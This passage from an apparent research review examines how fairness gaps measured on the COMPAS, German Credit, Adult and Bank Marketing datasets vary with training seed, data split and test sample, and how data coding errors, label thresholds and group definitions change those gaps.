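| COMPAS, race | Yes | 62.7 ± 1.4 | 38.5 ± 4.5 |
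| South German Credit, age | No | 77.4 ± 2.1 | 11.0 ± 5.9 |
| South German Credit, age | Yes | 77.3 ± 2.0 | 14.9 ± 6.6 |

The equal-opportunity gap varied about three times as much as accuracy, and Kamp and colleagues conclude that fairness metrics are less robust than performance metrics. Sample size explains nearly all of the difference. Accuracy on COMPAS uses all 1,150 defendants, while the gap uses only those with a new arrest, roughly 360 Black and 180 white defendants. If the true positive rates are near 50%, the gap's standard error should be about 4.6 percentage points, almost exactly the variation they found.

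The COMPAS gap without race as an input is nearly five standard deviations from zero, so resampling would almost never reverse it. The age gap in the credit data is more likely to reverse. Kamp and colleagues report only absolute gaps, but if the signed gaps are roughly normally distributed, about 4% of the test sets would favour the other age group. Regularization reduced that gap to 8.1 ± 5.2 points, which implies that it would reverse in about one test set in ten.

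Including race as an input raised the COMPAS gap by 17 points but accuracy by only half a point. That modelling choice had a much larger effect than resampling the test set.

The choice of test sample could account for all the variation that Han and colleagues observed in the equal-opportunity gap by race on COMPAS. The gap had a standard deviation of 3.95 points across their runs, in which the training set, test set and seed all changed. Resampling alone gave a standard deviation of 4.5 points on a test set of similar size.

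### Changing the split

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, were among the first to draw attention to the effect of the split. They randomly split each of their datasets, which included Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, ten times, using two thirds of the rows for training and one third for testing. On each split they trained support vector machines, decision trees, naive Bayes and logistic regression as baselines, along with several bias-reduction methods.

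Friedler and colleagues found that a single method's fairness results varied so much between splits that they recommended reporting results from a moderate number of splits rather than one. They plotted the standard deviations for Adult but did not list them. One method, which limits the statistical association between sex and the model's decisions, offered perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness by sex, but its ratio of women's to men's selection rates varied widely. Its results varied much more when the researchers combined race and sex into one attribute, which creates smaller groups.

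Part of this instability comes from using a ratio. In Han and colleagues' runs on Adult by sex, the standard deviation of the selection-rate ratio was 8% of its average, compared with 4% for the selection-rate gap. When few women receive a positive prediction, a small absolute change in their selection rate is a large relative change.

Every new split changes both the training and the test data, so these experiments cannot separate their effects. For German Credit by sex, a one-third test set contains only about 103 women, so test-set sampling alone would give the selection-rate gap a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Friedler and colleagues also trained each model only once per split, and later researchers criticized them for ignoring the randomness of training. That criticism matters little for logistic regression, which gives practically the same model each time it is trained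 on the same data.

*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) uses two procedures that come closer to separating the effects of seed, split and test sample, on benchmarks that include Adult and Bank Marketing. Both draw repeated samples of 1,000 rows. The first procedure trains a new classifier on each sample. The second trains one classifier and measures its fairness on each sample, so only the people in the test sample change.

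The sample size affects how stable a dataset's bias appears. A sample of 1,000 rows from Adult contains about 325 women, so the selection-rate gap by sex has a standard error of about 2.2 points. That is three times the standard error for a 20% test set, but a gap of 17 points would still be more than seven standard errors from zero. In Bank Marketing, 1,000 rows contain only about 48 clients outside the 25 to 60 age range, and the selection-rate gap by age has a standard error of about 4 points even if the model selects both groups equally often.

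In *TABFAIRGDT*, Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues (2025) generated synthetic training data with a weaker link between the protected attribute and the label. They found that results varied much more between data splits than between repeated runs of the generators on one split, so they ran each generator once per split. They do not report the size of this difference, and a generator's randomness is not the same as a baseline model's training seed.

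They also trained LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, on the original data. They divided each dataset into three parts and tested on each part in turn. For Adult by sex, the selection-rate gap was 17.8 ± 0.7 points and the AUC was 92.6 ± 0.1%. For Bank Marketing by marital status, the gap was 3.8 ± 0.3 points and the AUC was 93.1 ± 0.1%. A standard deviation from three results is only rough, but those for both gaps are close to the 0.6 points or so that sampling would produce.

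The Bank Marketing disparity is steadier here than in Han and colleagues' results by age, which had a standard deviation of 4.27 points. About a third of clients are unmarried, so each test set has over 4,000 of them, compared with about 214 people in Han and colleagues' smaller age group. Bank Marketing can therefore give a steady disparity when both groups are large, although using LightGBM instead of a neural network may also have helped.

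### Changing the training seed

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated the two main choices that a training seed controls. They trained networks with one layer of 64 neurons to predict income and employment from American Community Survey data, and to predict whether a person was smiling from features of CelebA photographs. Every run used the same split and made 300 full passes (epochs) through the training data. They compared women and men by average odds, the metric that Arévalo and Oliva used.

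They trained 50 networks with new starting weights and new data orders, 50 with only new weights, and 50 with only new data orders. On the income task, changing the data order alone produced about as much variation in average odds as changing both, while changing the weights alone produced much less. The networks' F1 scores varied over a much narrower range than their average odds.

Ganesh and colleagues also recorded the gap after each epoch from 100 to 300, and calculated how closely pairs of runs moved together.

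| Task and metric | Correlation with the same data order and different weights | Correlation with the same weights and different data orders |
|---|---|---|
| ACS income, average odds | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| ACS income, selection-rate gap | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| ACS employment, average odds | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| CelebA, average odds | 0.92 | 0.01 |

Two networks' gaps rose and fell together when the networks saw the examples in the same order, even though they started with different weights, but were almost unrelated when the networks started with identical weights and saw the examples in different orders. The pattern held when Ganesh and colleagues changed the batch size, the learning rate and the number of neurons. It weakened somewhat when they used dropout, switching off a random 30% of neurons at each step. The correlation was then 0.80 for networks with the same order and 0.13 for networks with different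 orders.

A network learns by processing a small batch of examples, here 128 people, and adjusting its weights to reduce its error on them. One epoch, a full pass through the training data, takes 1,070 batches for the income task, and the computer reshuffles the examples before the next epoch.

By epoch 100 the network's overall accuracy has levelled off, but each batch still moves the weights a little. The network becomes more likely to predict a high income for other women if the last few batches happen to contain many women with high incomes, and less likely if they contain few.

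These small movements can change predictions only for people whose scores are near the cut-off, and high-earning women are especially likely to be among them. They are the least common combination of sex and income in the training data, and the network's predictions are least certain for them. Over later epochs, the share of people whose prediction changed was almost twice as large for high-earning women as for any other combination. Because the group is small, these changes noticeably alter women's true positive rate but hardly affect overall accuracy.

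Ganesh and colleagues tested this explanation by taking 1,000 saved networks from different epochs of 50 runs and training them further on an identical sequence of batches. The networks' gaps converged within one epoch. Batches from the end of an epoch with a small gap produced small gaps, and those from the end of an epoch with a large gap produced large ones, so the latest updates determined most of the disparity.

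In a further test, the researchers kept the same training data but reordered it so that the last batches of an epoch had a chosen mix of high-earning and low-earning women. One epoch was enough to change each group's accuracy, while overall accuracy fell noticeably only for extreme mixes. An equal mix reduced the average odds gap about as much as some established bias-reduction methods. The gap was larger than the baseline's when the mix had one high earner for every three low earners.

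If the most recent training updates affect the gap most, each reshuffled epoch resembles a new draw from the distribution of possible gaps. Ganesh and colleagues therefore proposed estimating how much the gap varies between runs by measuring it after every epoch of a single run, once accuracy has levelled off. Measuring 50 epochs of one run takes about one fiftieth of the computing time of 50 separate runs.

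Ganesh and colleagues compared the final gaps from 200 runs with the gaps from epochs 100 to 300 of a single run. The two cumulative distributions differed by at most 0.07, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution, gave a p-value of 0.712. This is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the distributions are the same. The paper incorrectly describes it as the probability that they are the same. With about 200 values in each sample, a difference would have to exceed about 0.14 to be significant, so moderate differences remain possible.

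The shortcut needs a long series of late epochs, so it does not suit every experiment. Han and colleagues' networks, for example, made only about four passes through the Adult training data. The shortcut also uses a single test set, so it estimates variation from training but not from which people are sampled for the test set.

The income task's test set has about 39,000 people, judging by the number of batches, so sampling error is small and variation from training is easier to detect. The results show which training choice matters most in this task, but they do not show that data order matters more than the test sample in German Credit.

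*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* reports results for uncorrected networks trained on Adult and COMPAS with three training seeds. On Adult, the selection-rate gap by sex was 42, 36 and 40 points, while the AUC was 89% each time. On COMPAS, the gap by race was 20, 22 and 22 points, with an AUC of 71% or 72%. The experiment removed half the high-earning women from Adult and half the white defendants with a new arrest from COMPAS, so these gap sizes do not apply to the original files.

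Much of the variation on Adult came from tuning the cut-off. For each seed, the researchers chose the cut-off that maximized the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on a separate part of the data. The chosen cut-offs averaged 0.22, and the gap averaged 40 points with a standard deviation of about 3 points. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the gap averaged 24 points with a standard deviation of about 1 point. Changing the cut-off therefore moved the average gap by 16 points, compared with a range of 6 points between seeds. On COMPAS, the two cut-offs gave almost the same gap, 21 and 20 points.

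In larger models, training can add more uncertainty than test sampling. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found this when it adapted speech models with six different seeds. The normalized gap for ethnicity had a standard deviation of 0.108 across seeds, so two models trained once each must differ by about 0.30 before the difference exceeds what seeds alone would usually produce. This threshold is 1.96 × √2 × 0.108, where √2 accounts for random variation in both models. Six runs give only a rough estimate, and the threshold also depended on the amount of training data.

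### Repeating the same seed

Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) found in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* that the disparity can still vary between runs when the seed is fixed. They repeated training 16 times with the same data, split, settings, starting weights and data order. The runs still differed because computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which parallel processors add them can change the last digits of the result. Over many updates, these differences can lead to different models.

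They applied this procedure to five baselines and 22 bias-reduction methods on four image datasets, which gave 432 models. The largest range in the selection-rate gap was 12.6 points, from 27.3 to 39.9, for a CelebA model with a penalty meant to reduce bias. In earlier work, the same group found accuracy differences of up to 2.9 points between identical runs. The two maximums come from different experiments, so their ratio does not measure how much less stable fairness is than accuracy.

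The range over 16 runs is also larger than the difference a researcher would usually see between two runs. The standard deviation for the CelebA model was 2.9 points, so two identical runs would differ by about 3.3 points on average if the gaps are normally distributed.

The baselines in these experiments sometimes varied much less. For an uncorrected model that labels objects in photographs, the selection-rate gap averaged over all labels varied by less than 0.1 points. For an uncorrected CelebA model, the gap in true positive rates ranged from 22.6 to 24.7 points. But averages over many labels can hide large changes. For one object label, a measure based on the ratio of selection rates ranged from no disparity in one run to the maximum possible in another.

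A small difference between runs can change whether a model meets a fairness threshold. Qian and colleagues repeated training for a published bias-reduction method and measured a disparity of 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in another. A 20% limit that has featured in an American legal case lies between the two. In 14 of 154 comparisons, a method had a larger disparity than its baseline on average but a smaller one in at least one pairing of single runs. Only 11 of the 32 papers they surveyed on fairness in deep learning used multiple identical runs.

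We can infer little from these image results about the size of the effect on the four tabular datasets. Regularized logistic regression has a single best solution, so rounding differences should have almost no effect if training reaches that solution. Small neural networks lack this guarantee, but they involve far fewer calculations than the image models.

### Which source matters most

The ranking depends on group size, model type and how researchers set the cut-off. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points, which refer to the selection-rate gap unless the table lists another metric.

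| Dataset and attribute | Model | Main source of variation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex or age | Neural network | Test sample | Sampling predicts about as much variation as Han and colleagues observed |
| COMPAS, race | Logistic regression | Test sample | 4.5 in the equal-opportunity gap when only the test set changes |
| COMPAS, race | Neural network | Probably the test sample | About 2.4 expected from sampling, and about 1 between seeds |
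| Adult, sex | Neural network, cut-off of 0.5 | Test sample, with little variation overall | 0.7 observed and 0.7 expected from sampling |
| Adult, sex | Neural network, tuned cut-off | Tuning of the cut-off | About 3 between seeds, compared with 1 at a fixed cut-off |
| Bank Marketing, age | Neural network | Differences between trained networks | 4.3 observed and 2.4 expected from sampling |

A larger test set reduces sampling error but does not make two trained networks more alike. Variation from training is therefore hard to see in German Credit, which is small, and easier to see in large census data.

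Flexible models' predictions vary more with the training data, which is why Cooper and colleagues' random forests disagreed about more COMPAS defendants than their logistic regressions did. But changes in individual predictions can partly cancel within a group, so the variation in the gap between groups need not increase as much.

The ranking also determines whether extra seeds are worthwhile. If variation from sampling and variation from training are independent, their variances add. For Bank Marketing by age, training then accounts for a standard deviation of √(4.3² − 2.4²), or about 3.6 points. If all of this came from the seed, averaging ten seeds on each split would reduce the standard deviation between splits from 4.3 to about 2.7 points. New training data probably causes some of the training variation, so the improvement would be smaller. For German Credit by age, sampling explains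 the whole observed spread, so extra seeds would hardly help.

### Repeatable and representative results

Fixing the seed lets other researchers check a calculation, because they start with the same weights and use the same data order. If the seed also controls the split, they test the model on the same people. But each seed gives only one of many possible data orders and test sets. In Bank Marketing, repeated runs consistently give an age gap of 6.6 points with one seed and 15.2 points with another.

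Agreement across many seeds can also be uninformative. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines a system that identifies at-risk students and a correction applied to its predictions. Every group metric for gender and residency was identical across 20 seeds. The residency correction changed 706 predictions each time, all for international students. It selects the group to adjust based on group sizes, which do not depend on the seed, so the 20 repetitions confirm only that the procedure is deterministic.

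Intervals need to account for which people are in the data as well as for variation between seeds. In an experiment with ten splits, *The Pokémon Theorem* uses a two-level bootstrap that resamples the seeds, then the rows within each seed. In another experiment, every seed uses all the COMPAS rows, so differences between seeds cannot reflect which defendants are in the data. The interval in that experiment comes from resampling the whole dataset 200 times.

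## How labels, group definitions and data errors change the measured disparity

Changing the seed or split cannot reveal an error in a dataset, because every run uses the same file. Researchers also decide before the first split which rows to keep, how to group people and what counts as a positive label. On Adult and Bank Marketing, these choices can change the measured gap between groups by more than 10 percentage points. On German Credit, an error in the code table makes it impossible to measure the gap between men and women in the full file.

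### German Credit: a column that doesn't identify sex

German Credit records sex only in a column that combines it with marital status. Researchers have usually read this column with a faulty code table, which the statistical software company SAS reproduces in its description of the data. The statistician Ulrike Grömping published a correction in 2019. In the corrected version of the file, code 2 covers both single men and women who are not single, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019). The next table compares the old and corrected meanings, with the number of borrowers under each code.

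| Code | Old meaning | Corrected meaning | Borrowers | Good credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men | 50 | 60.0% |
| 2 | Divorced, separated or married women | Women who are not single, and single men | 310 | 64.8% |
| 3 | Single men | Married or widowed men | 548 | 73.4% |
| 4 | Married or widowed men | Single women | 92 | 72.8% |

The usual coding counts the 310 borrowers with code 2 as women and everyone else as men. But code 2 also includes an unknown number of single men, and the other codes include 92 single women. The data do show the familiar gap of 7.5 percentage points in good credit between code 2 and the other three codes, but this gap doesn't measure the difference between women and men.

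When Cooper and colleagues dropped the 310 ambiguous rows, 92 women and 598 men remained. Their logistic regressions classified 88.8% of women and 80.0% of men as good risks, whereas a researcher using the old code table would expect a gap in favour of men.

The reversal is weak evidence that models favour women. Among the remaining borrowers, 72.8% of women and 72.2% of men have good credit, so the labels hardly differ by sex. In Cooper and colleagues' test sets for logistic regression, about 80% of women had good credit, an unusually high share that may explain part of the gap. A 20% test set would also contain only about 18 women, which raises the noise floor from 5.3 points under the usual coding to about 8.

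After the ambiguous rows are dropped, all the remaining women are single and all the remaining men are married, widowed, divorced or separated. Any gap between them could come from marital status instead of sex, and no statistical adjustment can separate the two because the remaining rows include no single men or married women.

We can roughly estimate the possible gap in the whole file if we assume that men and women with code 2 are equally likely to have good credit. If all 310 people with code 2 are women, 66.7% of women and 72.2% of men in the file have good credit, a gap of 5.6 points before rounding. If all 310 are men, 72.8% of women and 69.7% of men have good credit. The gap changes direction when about 50 of the 310 are women. The possible range is much wider without the assumption of equal rates within code 2.

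The correction matters less for other attributes. Szepannek and Lübke (2021) explain in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* that Grömping corrected 11 of the 20 predictors, including the borrower's checking account, credit history and savings. In several of these columns, the old table attached the wrong names to the categories. A model that gives each category its own yes-or-no column makes the same predictions whatever the categories are called, so correcting the names changes how its predictions are explained but not its gap by age.

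The names do matter if a column defines the groups. The old table listed 96.3% of borrowers as foreign workers, but the correct share is 3.7%. A study that compared foreign workers with others would have reported a gap of the right size in the wrong direction. The smaller group would also have had only about seven people in a 20% test set, with a noise floor of about 13 points.

Szepannek and Lübke removed the sex column. To test a fairness method, they created an artificial gender variable and controlled how strongly it was related to the status of the borrower's checking account. This gives researchers a known disparity to remove, but the results don't show how real men and women are treated.

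Even the age gap, which the coding error does not affect, depends on the compilers' oversampling of bad loans. Szepannek and Lübke note that about 5% of loans in the original sources were bad, compared with 30% in the file. If the compilers sampled at random within the good loans and within the bad ones, researchers can undo the oversampling by giving each good loan a weight of 0.95/0.70 and each bad loan a weight of 0.05/0.30. Among borrowers aged 25 or under, 110 have good credit and 80 bad, so the weighted share of bad loans is

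(80 × 0.167) / (80 × 0.167 + 110 × 1.357) = 8.2%.

In the reweighted data, the default rate is 4.4% for older borrowers and about 8.2% for young ones, so the gap in good credit by age falls from 14.9 points to 3.8. A model trained on these data and used with a cut-off of 0.5 would approve nearly everyone, since few borrowers would have a predicted default risk that high. Its selection-rate gap could be close to zero, although young borrowers would still default almost twice as often. A bank would be unlikely to use that cut-off, because a default costs it far more than a refused loan.

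### COMPAS: filters, a date error and the meaning of an arrest

ProPublica obtained records for 11,757 defendants and reduced them to 10,331, then to a file of 7,214 for studying new arrests within two years. The common version with 6,172 rows also excludes people whose charge date was more than 30 days from their arrest, because the risk score may then refer to a different offence. Kamp and colleagues used 6,150 training and test rows, which matches the number of Black and white defendants in the file of 7,214, so they evidently dropped defendants of other races and did not apply the 30-day filter.

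The 30-day filter removes about 14% of Black defendants and about the same share of white defendants. Their base rates are about 51% and 39% in the larger file and 52.3% and 39.1% after filtering, so the gap widens by about one point. This is much less than the 3.1-point standard error of a selection-rate gap on one 20% test set.

A more serious error affects both versions. The economist Matias Barenstein found it in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* by plotting defendants by the date of their COMPAS screening. ProPublica collected arrests through the end of March 2016, so it could follow defendants for a full two years only if they were screened by 1 April 2014. It correctly removed defendants screened after that date who had no new arrest, but kept those who had one.

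This error came from how ProPublica selected people. It kept a person if it had observed them for two years or if police had arrested them again within two years. Everyone in the second category has a known label, but people screened after April 2014 could qualify only if they had been arrested again. This added 998 people, all with positive labels.

Removing them leaves 6,216 defendants and lowers the base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The rate falls from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. The difference between the groups barely changes, from about 12 points to 13, but the ratio rises from about 1.3 to 1.4. The 6,172-row version still has a base rate of about 45%, so the 30-day filter does not remove the error.

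Barenstein then compared the commercial COMPAS score's errors in both files. The false positive rates stayed at 44.8% for Black and 23.5% for white defendants. They could not change, because the correction removes only people with a new arrest, and the false positive rate is calculated only from people without one. The overall false negative rate also hardly changed, at about 37%, because the score rated similar shares of the removed people (62%) and the remaining rearrested people (63%) as medium or high risk.

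Other measures changed more. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, the share with a new arrest fell from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. These shares depend on how many people in the file have a new arrest, so the correction can change them even if the scores stay the same.

Barenstein's comparison keeps the score fixed. A model trained on the corrected data would learn the lower base rate and assign lower probabilities. The correction removes 30.7% of the people labelled as having a new arrest. If those removed resemble the rest of that group, the odds of a new arrest for a given kind of defendant fall to 0.693 times their previous value. A probability of 50% would become 0.693/1.693, or about 41%, and only defendants who previously scored above 59% would exceed a cut-off of 0.5.

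The model would therefore predict fewer new arrests in both groups. The change in the selection-rate gap would depend on how many Black and white defendants score between 50% and 59%, and many COMPAS scores lie near the cut-off. Han and colleagues found stable gaps in the uncorrected file, but the gaps in the corrected file could be noticeably larger or smaller. They are much less likely to reverse direction, because the difference in base rates barely changes.

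Researchers also group defendants by race in different ways. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) found eight ways of processing the race column, most of which leave two groups. In the 6,172-row file, the base rate (the share of defendants with a new arrest) is 13.2 points higher for Black than for white defendants, about 14 points higher for Black defendants than for everyone else, and about 10 points higher for non-white than for white defendants. The last gap is smaller because the non-white group includes defendants who are neither Black nor white, and their base rate, about 36%, is lower than that of white defendants.

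The measured disparity depends on which outcome the model predicts. ProPublica also released data on new arrests for violent crimes, which Le Quy and colleagues reduce to 4,020 rows. About 16% of these defendants have a positive label, compared with 45% in the data on new arrests of any kind. A model with a cut-off of 0.5 would predict few violent arrests for either group, so its selection-rate gap would probably be smaller and depend heavily on small changes in the scores, as in Bank Marketing.

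Both outcomes record arrests rather than offences. Bao, Zhou and colleagues raised this objection in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), arguing that data from risk assessment tools contain measurement errors and biases that limit what fairness experiments can establish about the justice system. Some people who offend are never arrested, and the chance of arrest can depend on where police patrol and whom they stop.

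If Black and white defendants reoffend at the same rate, whatever that rate is, and police arrest only people who have offended, then unequal arrest rates would explain the whole label gap only if Black offenders were 1.34 times as likely to be arrested as white offenders. For example, if 60% of each group reoffends, police would have to arrest 87% of the Black offenders and 65% of the white offenders to produce the recorded rates of 52.3% and 39.1%. The file cannot show what the real ratio is.

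In this example, a model that predicted every arrest correctly would have a selection-rate gap of 13 points, while one that predicted every offence correctly would have none. The second model would also appear to make many false positives, because people who offended without being arrested would be labelled negative. Repeating the experiment on a new split would produce the same misleading comparison.

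### Adult: the effect of the $50,000 threshold

Adult reduces income to a yes-or-no label using a $50,000 threshold, which was near the 69th percentile of men's incomes in the file and the 89th percentile of women's. A different threshold would have produced a different gap between the same men and women.

The next table illustrates this with a simple model. It assumes that log income is normally distributed with the same spread for men and women, and places the two means 0.72 standard deviations apart to reproduce the base rates in Adult.

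| Threshold | Men above it | Women above it | Gap (points) | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 10.0% | 2.3% | 7.7 | 0.23 |
| $50,000, as in Adult | 31.3% | 11.4% | 19.9 | 0.36 |
| Men's median income | 50.0% | 23.6% | 26.4 | 0.47 |
| Midway between the two medians | 64.0% | 36.0% | 28.0 | 0.56 |
| Very low | 90.0% | 71.4% | 18.6 | 0.79 |

Lowering the threshold from $50,000 would at first increase the difference between the groups, even as the ratio moved closer to equality. Researchers who measured disparity by the difference could therefore disagree with those who used the ratio about which label was more biased. Real incomes do not follow this model exactly, partly because more women work part-time, but other distributions can produce the same conflict.

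In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt, Miller and Schmidt criticized Adult's $50,000 income threshold and built the American Community Survey tasks that Han and colleagues later used. These tasks cover all US states and several years, and researchers can choose their own income threshold. The standard task keeps $50,000, though $50,000 in 1994 was worth about $85,000 in 2018 dollars.

Cooper and colleagues trained the same types of model on Adult and on the new task's data for California. The next table shows the gaps between men and women in percentage points, and men have the higher rate in every case. It includes Han and colleagues' neural network for comparison. The label gaps are calculated from Cooper and colleagues' selection rates and errors.

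| | Adult, United States, 1994 | ACS income, California |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 20.3 | 11.6 |
| Logistic regression | 18.3 | 2.7 |
| Decision tree | 20.3 | 7.5 |
| Random forest | 20.0 | 7.4 |
| Neural network (Han and colleagues) | 16.7 | 9.1 |

Inflation alone probably does not explain the smaller label gap. In the California data, about 46.5% of men and 34.9% of women earn over $50,000. If men's and women's incomes were as far apart as in the simple model of Adult, and 46.5% of men still earned over $50,000, only about 21% of women would, a gap of around 25 points. The two income distributions must therefore be closer together in the California data. This comparison cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of using one state instead of the whole country.

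The way Cooper and colleagues entered the features may partly explain why the gap is only 2.7 points for logistic regression but 9.1 points for the neural network. Their California data have eight features, compared with 97 for Adult, which suggests that they entered categories such as occupation as plain numbers. In a logistic regression, each step up in the occupation code would then change the predicted odds of a high income by the same factor, which makes little sense for a list of jobs. The model could therefore learn less from occupation, including how men's and women's jobs differ. Decision trees can divide the list of codes in many places, so this choice should affect them less.

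These gaps vary little from split to split. A research team could therefore get a precise and repeatable answer of 3, 9 or 20 points to what sounds like the same question, which is how much more often a model predicts an income over $50,000 for men than for women.

The measured gap on Adult also depends on how people are grouped by race. The gap between white and Black people is 13.6 points, but it shrinks to 10.4 points when all non-white people are merged into one group. This happens because the merged group includes Asian and Pacific Islander people, who have a slightly higher base rate than white people.

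### Bank Marketing: competing groups and an unavailable feature

In nine articles that used Bank Marketing, Simson and colleagues found seven different combinations of file version, protected attribute and grouping. Some articles compared clients by age, others by marital status or job. Those that used age grouped clients in three different ways.

In Bank Marketing, the share of clients labelled as subscribers differs by 23.8 percentage points between those outside the 25 to 60 age range and those inside it. If the smaller group contains only clients under 25, the difference is about 11 points. Most of the change comes from clients over 60, close to half of whom subscribe. A single cut-off at 25 puts them in the larger group, where they make up only about 2% of clients and barely affect the average.

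The gap by marital status is smaller but easier to measure. Le Quy and colleagues count 27,214 married and 17,997 unmarried clients in the 45,211-row version. A 20% test set would contain about 5,440 married and 3,600 unmarried clients, so the noise floor for a model that selects 8% of clients would be about 0.5 points. Panagiotou and colleagues found a 3.8-point gap, about eight times that floor.

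The two Bank Marketing files contain almost the same number of clients outside the 25 to 60 age range, with 1,997 in the larger file and 1,978 in the smaller one, even though the smaller file has 4,023 fewer rows. The smaller file adds economic indicators such as an interest rate, so a model trained on it can learn that subscriptions were more common in some economic conditions than in others.

A bigger problem is the feature that records the length of the marketing call. Le Quy and colleagues report that 98.5% of clients whose last call took less than two minutes did not subscribe, while 48.4% of those who talked for more than ten minutes did. The bank learns the length of a call only when it ends, and by then it often knows the client's answer, so a model that uses this feature cannot help the bank decide whom to call.

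Han and colleagues' AUC of about 94% suggests that their network used call duration, since researchers who leave it out usually report much lower figures. Without call duration, the network would be less certain about most clients and would score fewer of them above 0.5. That alone could shrink the selection-rate gap by age. The gap could also grow in relative terms, because the network would have to rely more on features related to age, such as being retired or a student. The gap from a model with call duration is therefore a poor guide to the disparity in a real marketing campaign.

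Researchers can disagree about whether the labels are biased. Le Quy and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which others, and treat a dataset as biased if the diagram connects a protected attribute to the label. Their diagrams don't connect age or marital status to subscriptions in Bank Marketing, or age or sex to the label in German Credit.

This is consistent with the large differences in base rates, because the method adds a connection only if it improves the diagram's fit to the whole file enough to justify the extra complexity. Clients outside the 25 to 60 range make up 4.4% of Bank Marketing, so even a large difference between them and other clients may not improve the overall fit enough. The diagram can summarize the main relationships in a dataset well and still omit a disparity that affects a small group.

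### Varying the choices systematically

Simson and colleagues tested whether the seven versions of Bank Marketing lead to the same choice of model. On each version, they trained a logistic regression and 12 models from an automated machine learning library. They ranked the 13 models by F1 score and by equalized-odds gap, each averaged over ten splits. They then compared the rankings between versions using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

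The average correlation between versions was 0.75 for F1 scores and 0.04 for equalized-odds gaps. Models therefore ranked similarly on predictive performance across versions, but a model's fairness ranking on one version barely predicted its ranking on another. In one single-run comparison, the second-fairest model under one version was the second-least fair under another. Simson and colleagues found similar instability when they repeated the analysis with methods designed to reduce bias.

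Besides preprocessing, sampling noise may contribute to the low correlation. Within a version and split, the equalized-odds gaps of the best and worst models differed by only 10 points on average. The gap in true positive rates by age has a standard error of about 4.7 points on a single test set, so the order of many models could be due to chance. Comparing models on the same test set removes some of this noise, and averaging ten splits removes more, but neither removes all of it.

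If two noisy rankings have the same true order, the expected correlation between them is roughly the share of the variation between models that is real. If the true fairness order were the same in every version of Bank Marketing, a correlation of 0.04 would mean that nearly all the measured differences between models were noise. If the measurements were precise, it would mean that the true order changed with the preprocessing. In either case, a researcher could not rely on one version to choose the fairest model for another. Comparing rankings from different splits of the same version would help distinguish between these explanations.

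The effect of a choice on the size of a gap is easier to compare with the effect of a new split. The next table compares the change from one choice with the standard deviation of the selection-rate gap across Han and colleagues' ten runs. The comparison is approximate because most of the changes are measured on labels, as few researchers have retrained the same model under both choices.

| Dataset and attribute | Alternatives | Gap under each (points) | Standard deviation between runs |
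|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Adult, or the California survey data | 20.0 or 7.4, random forest predictions | 0.7 |
| Bank Marketing, age | Outside 25 to 60, or under 25 | 24 or 11, labels | 4.3 |
| German Credit, age | 30% bad loans, or reweighted to 5% | 14.9 or 3.8, labels | 6.0 |
| German Credit, sex | Usual coding, or ambiguous rows dropped | 7.5 favouring men or 0.6 favouring women, labels | 4.4 |
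| COMPAS, race | Black and all others, or white and all others | 14 or 10, labels | 3.5 |
| COMPAS, race | With or without the 998 late cases | 12 or 13, labels | 3.5 |

On Adult, the change is about 18 times the standard deviation between runs, so more splits would tell a researcher almost nothing more about the uncertainty. On COMPAS, the way race is grouped affects the measured disparity about as much as the random choice of split does, and the date error affects it less. On German Credit, both sources of uncertainty are large, and correcting the data increases the random variation in the disparity by sex because it removes almost a third of the borrowers.

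In a multiverse analysis, researchers examine many such choices together. They list the defensible options at each step, run the experiment with every combination, and record the gap each time. For Bank Marketing, two file versions, three age groupings, and separate choices about whether to keep missing values and call duration would give 24 combinations (2 × 3 × 2 × 2). Testing each combination on ten splits would take 240 runs, which is feasible for small tabular models.

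Simson, Pfisterer and Kern introduced the method to fairness research in *One Model Many Scores* (2024), using a model that predicts public health insurance coverage. They found that the same model could get very different fairness results depending on how it was evaluated. Someone could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair by searching for a favourable evaluation and reporting only that one. Publishing the results for every combination of evaluation decisions makes such selection easier to detect.

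Researchers can average the gap over repeated splits because each split estimates the same gap. Averaging over the three age groupings in Bank Marketing would combine gaps between different sets of people, and the result would describe none of them. Researchers can report the average and standard deviation over splits for each combination of label, group definition and treatment of data errors, then show which choices change the direction of the gap or move it below the noise floor.

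## What unstable bias means for claims about bias-reduction methods

Researchers usually show that a method reduces bias by comparing the gap that remains after applying it with the baseline model's gap. The comparison is informative only if the baseline has a gap to remove and the experiment measures it precisely enough. On German Credit by sex, even a perfect method could lower the average measured gap by only about 2 points, and many papers don't report enough detail for readers to judge whether an improvement of that size could be due to chance.

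### How many runs papers report

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort et al., 2022) surveyed 341 publications on reducing bias in classifiers, 324 of which included experiments. Of those, 77% used Adult, 51% used COMPAS, 30% used German Credit and 12% used Bank Marketing. These shares are much higher than in the survey by Fabris and colleagues, which counted articles on every kind of algorithmic fairness. The publications used 2.7 datasets on average, so one unsuitable dataset can make up a large part of a paper's evidence.

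Only 143 of the 324 publications state how many splits they used. Of those, 54 used ten and 42 used five. Some of the publications that don't give a number may have used the training and test split that comes with Adult. Sharing that split makes results easier to compare, but it also means they all depend on the same test set.

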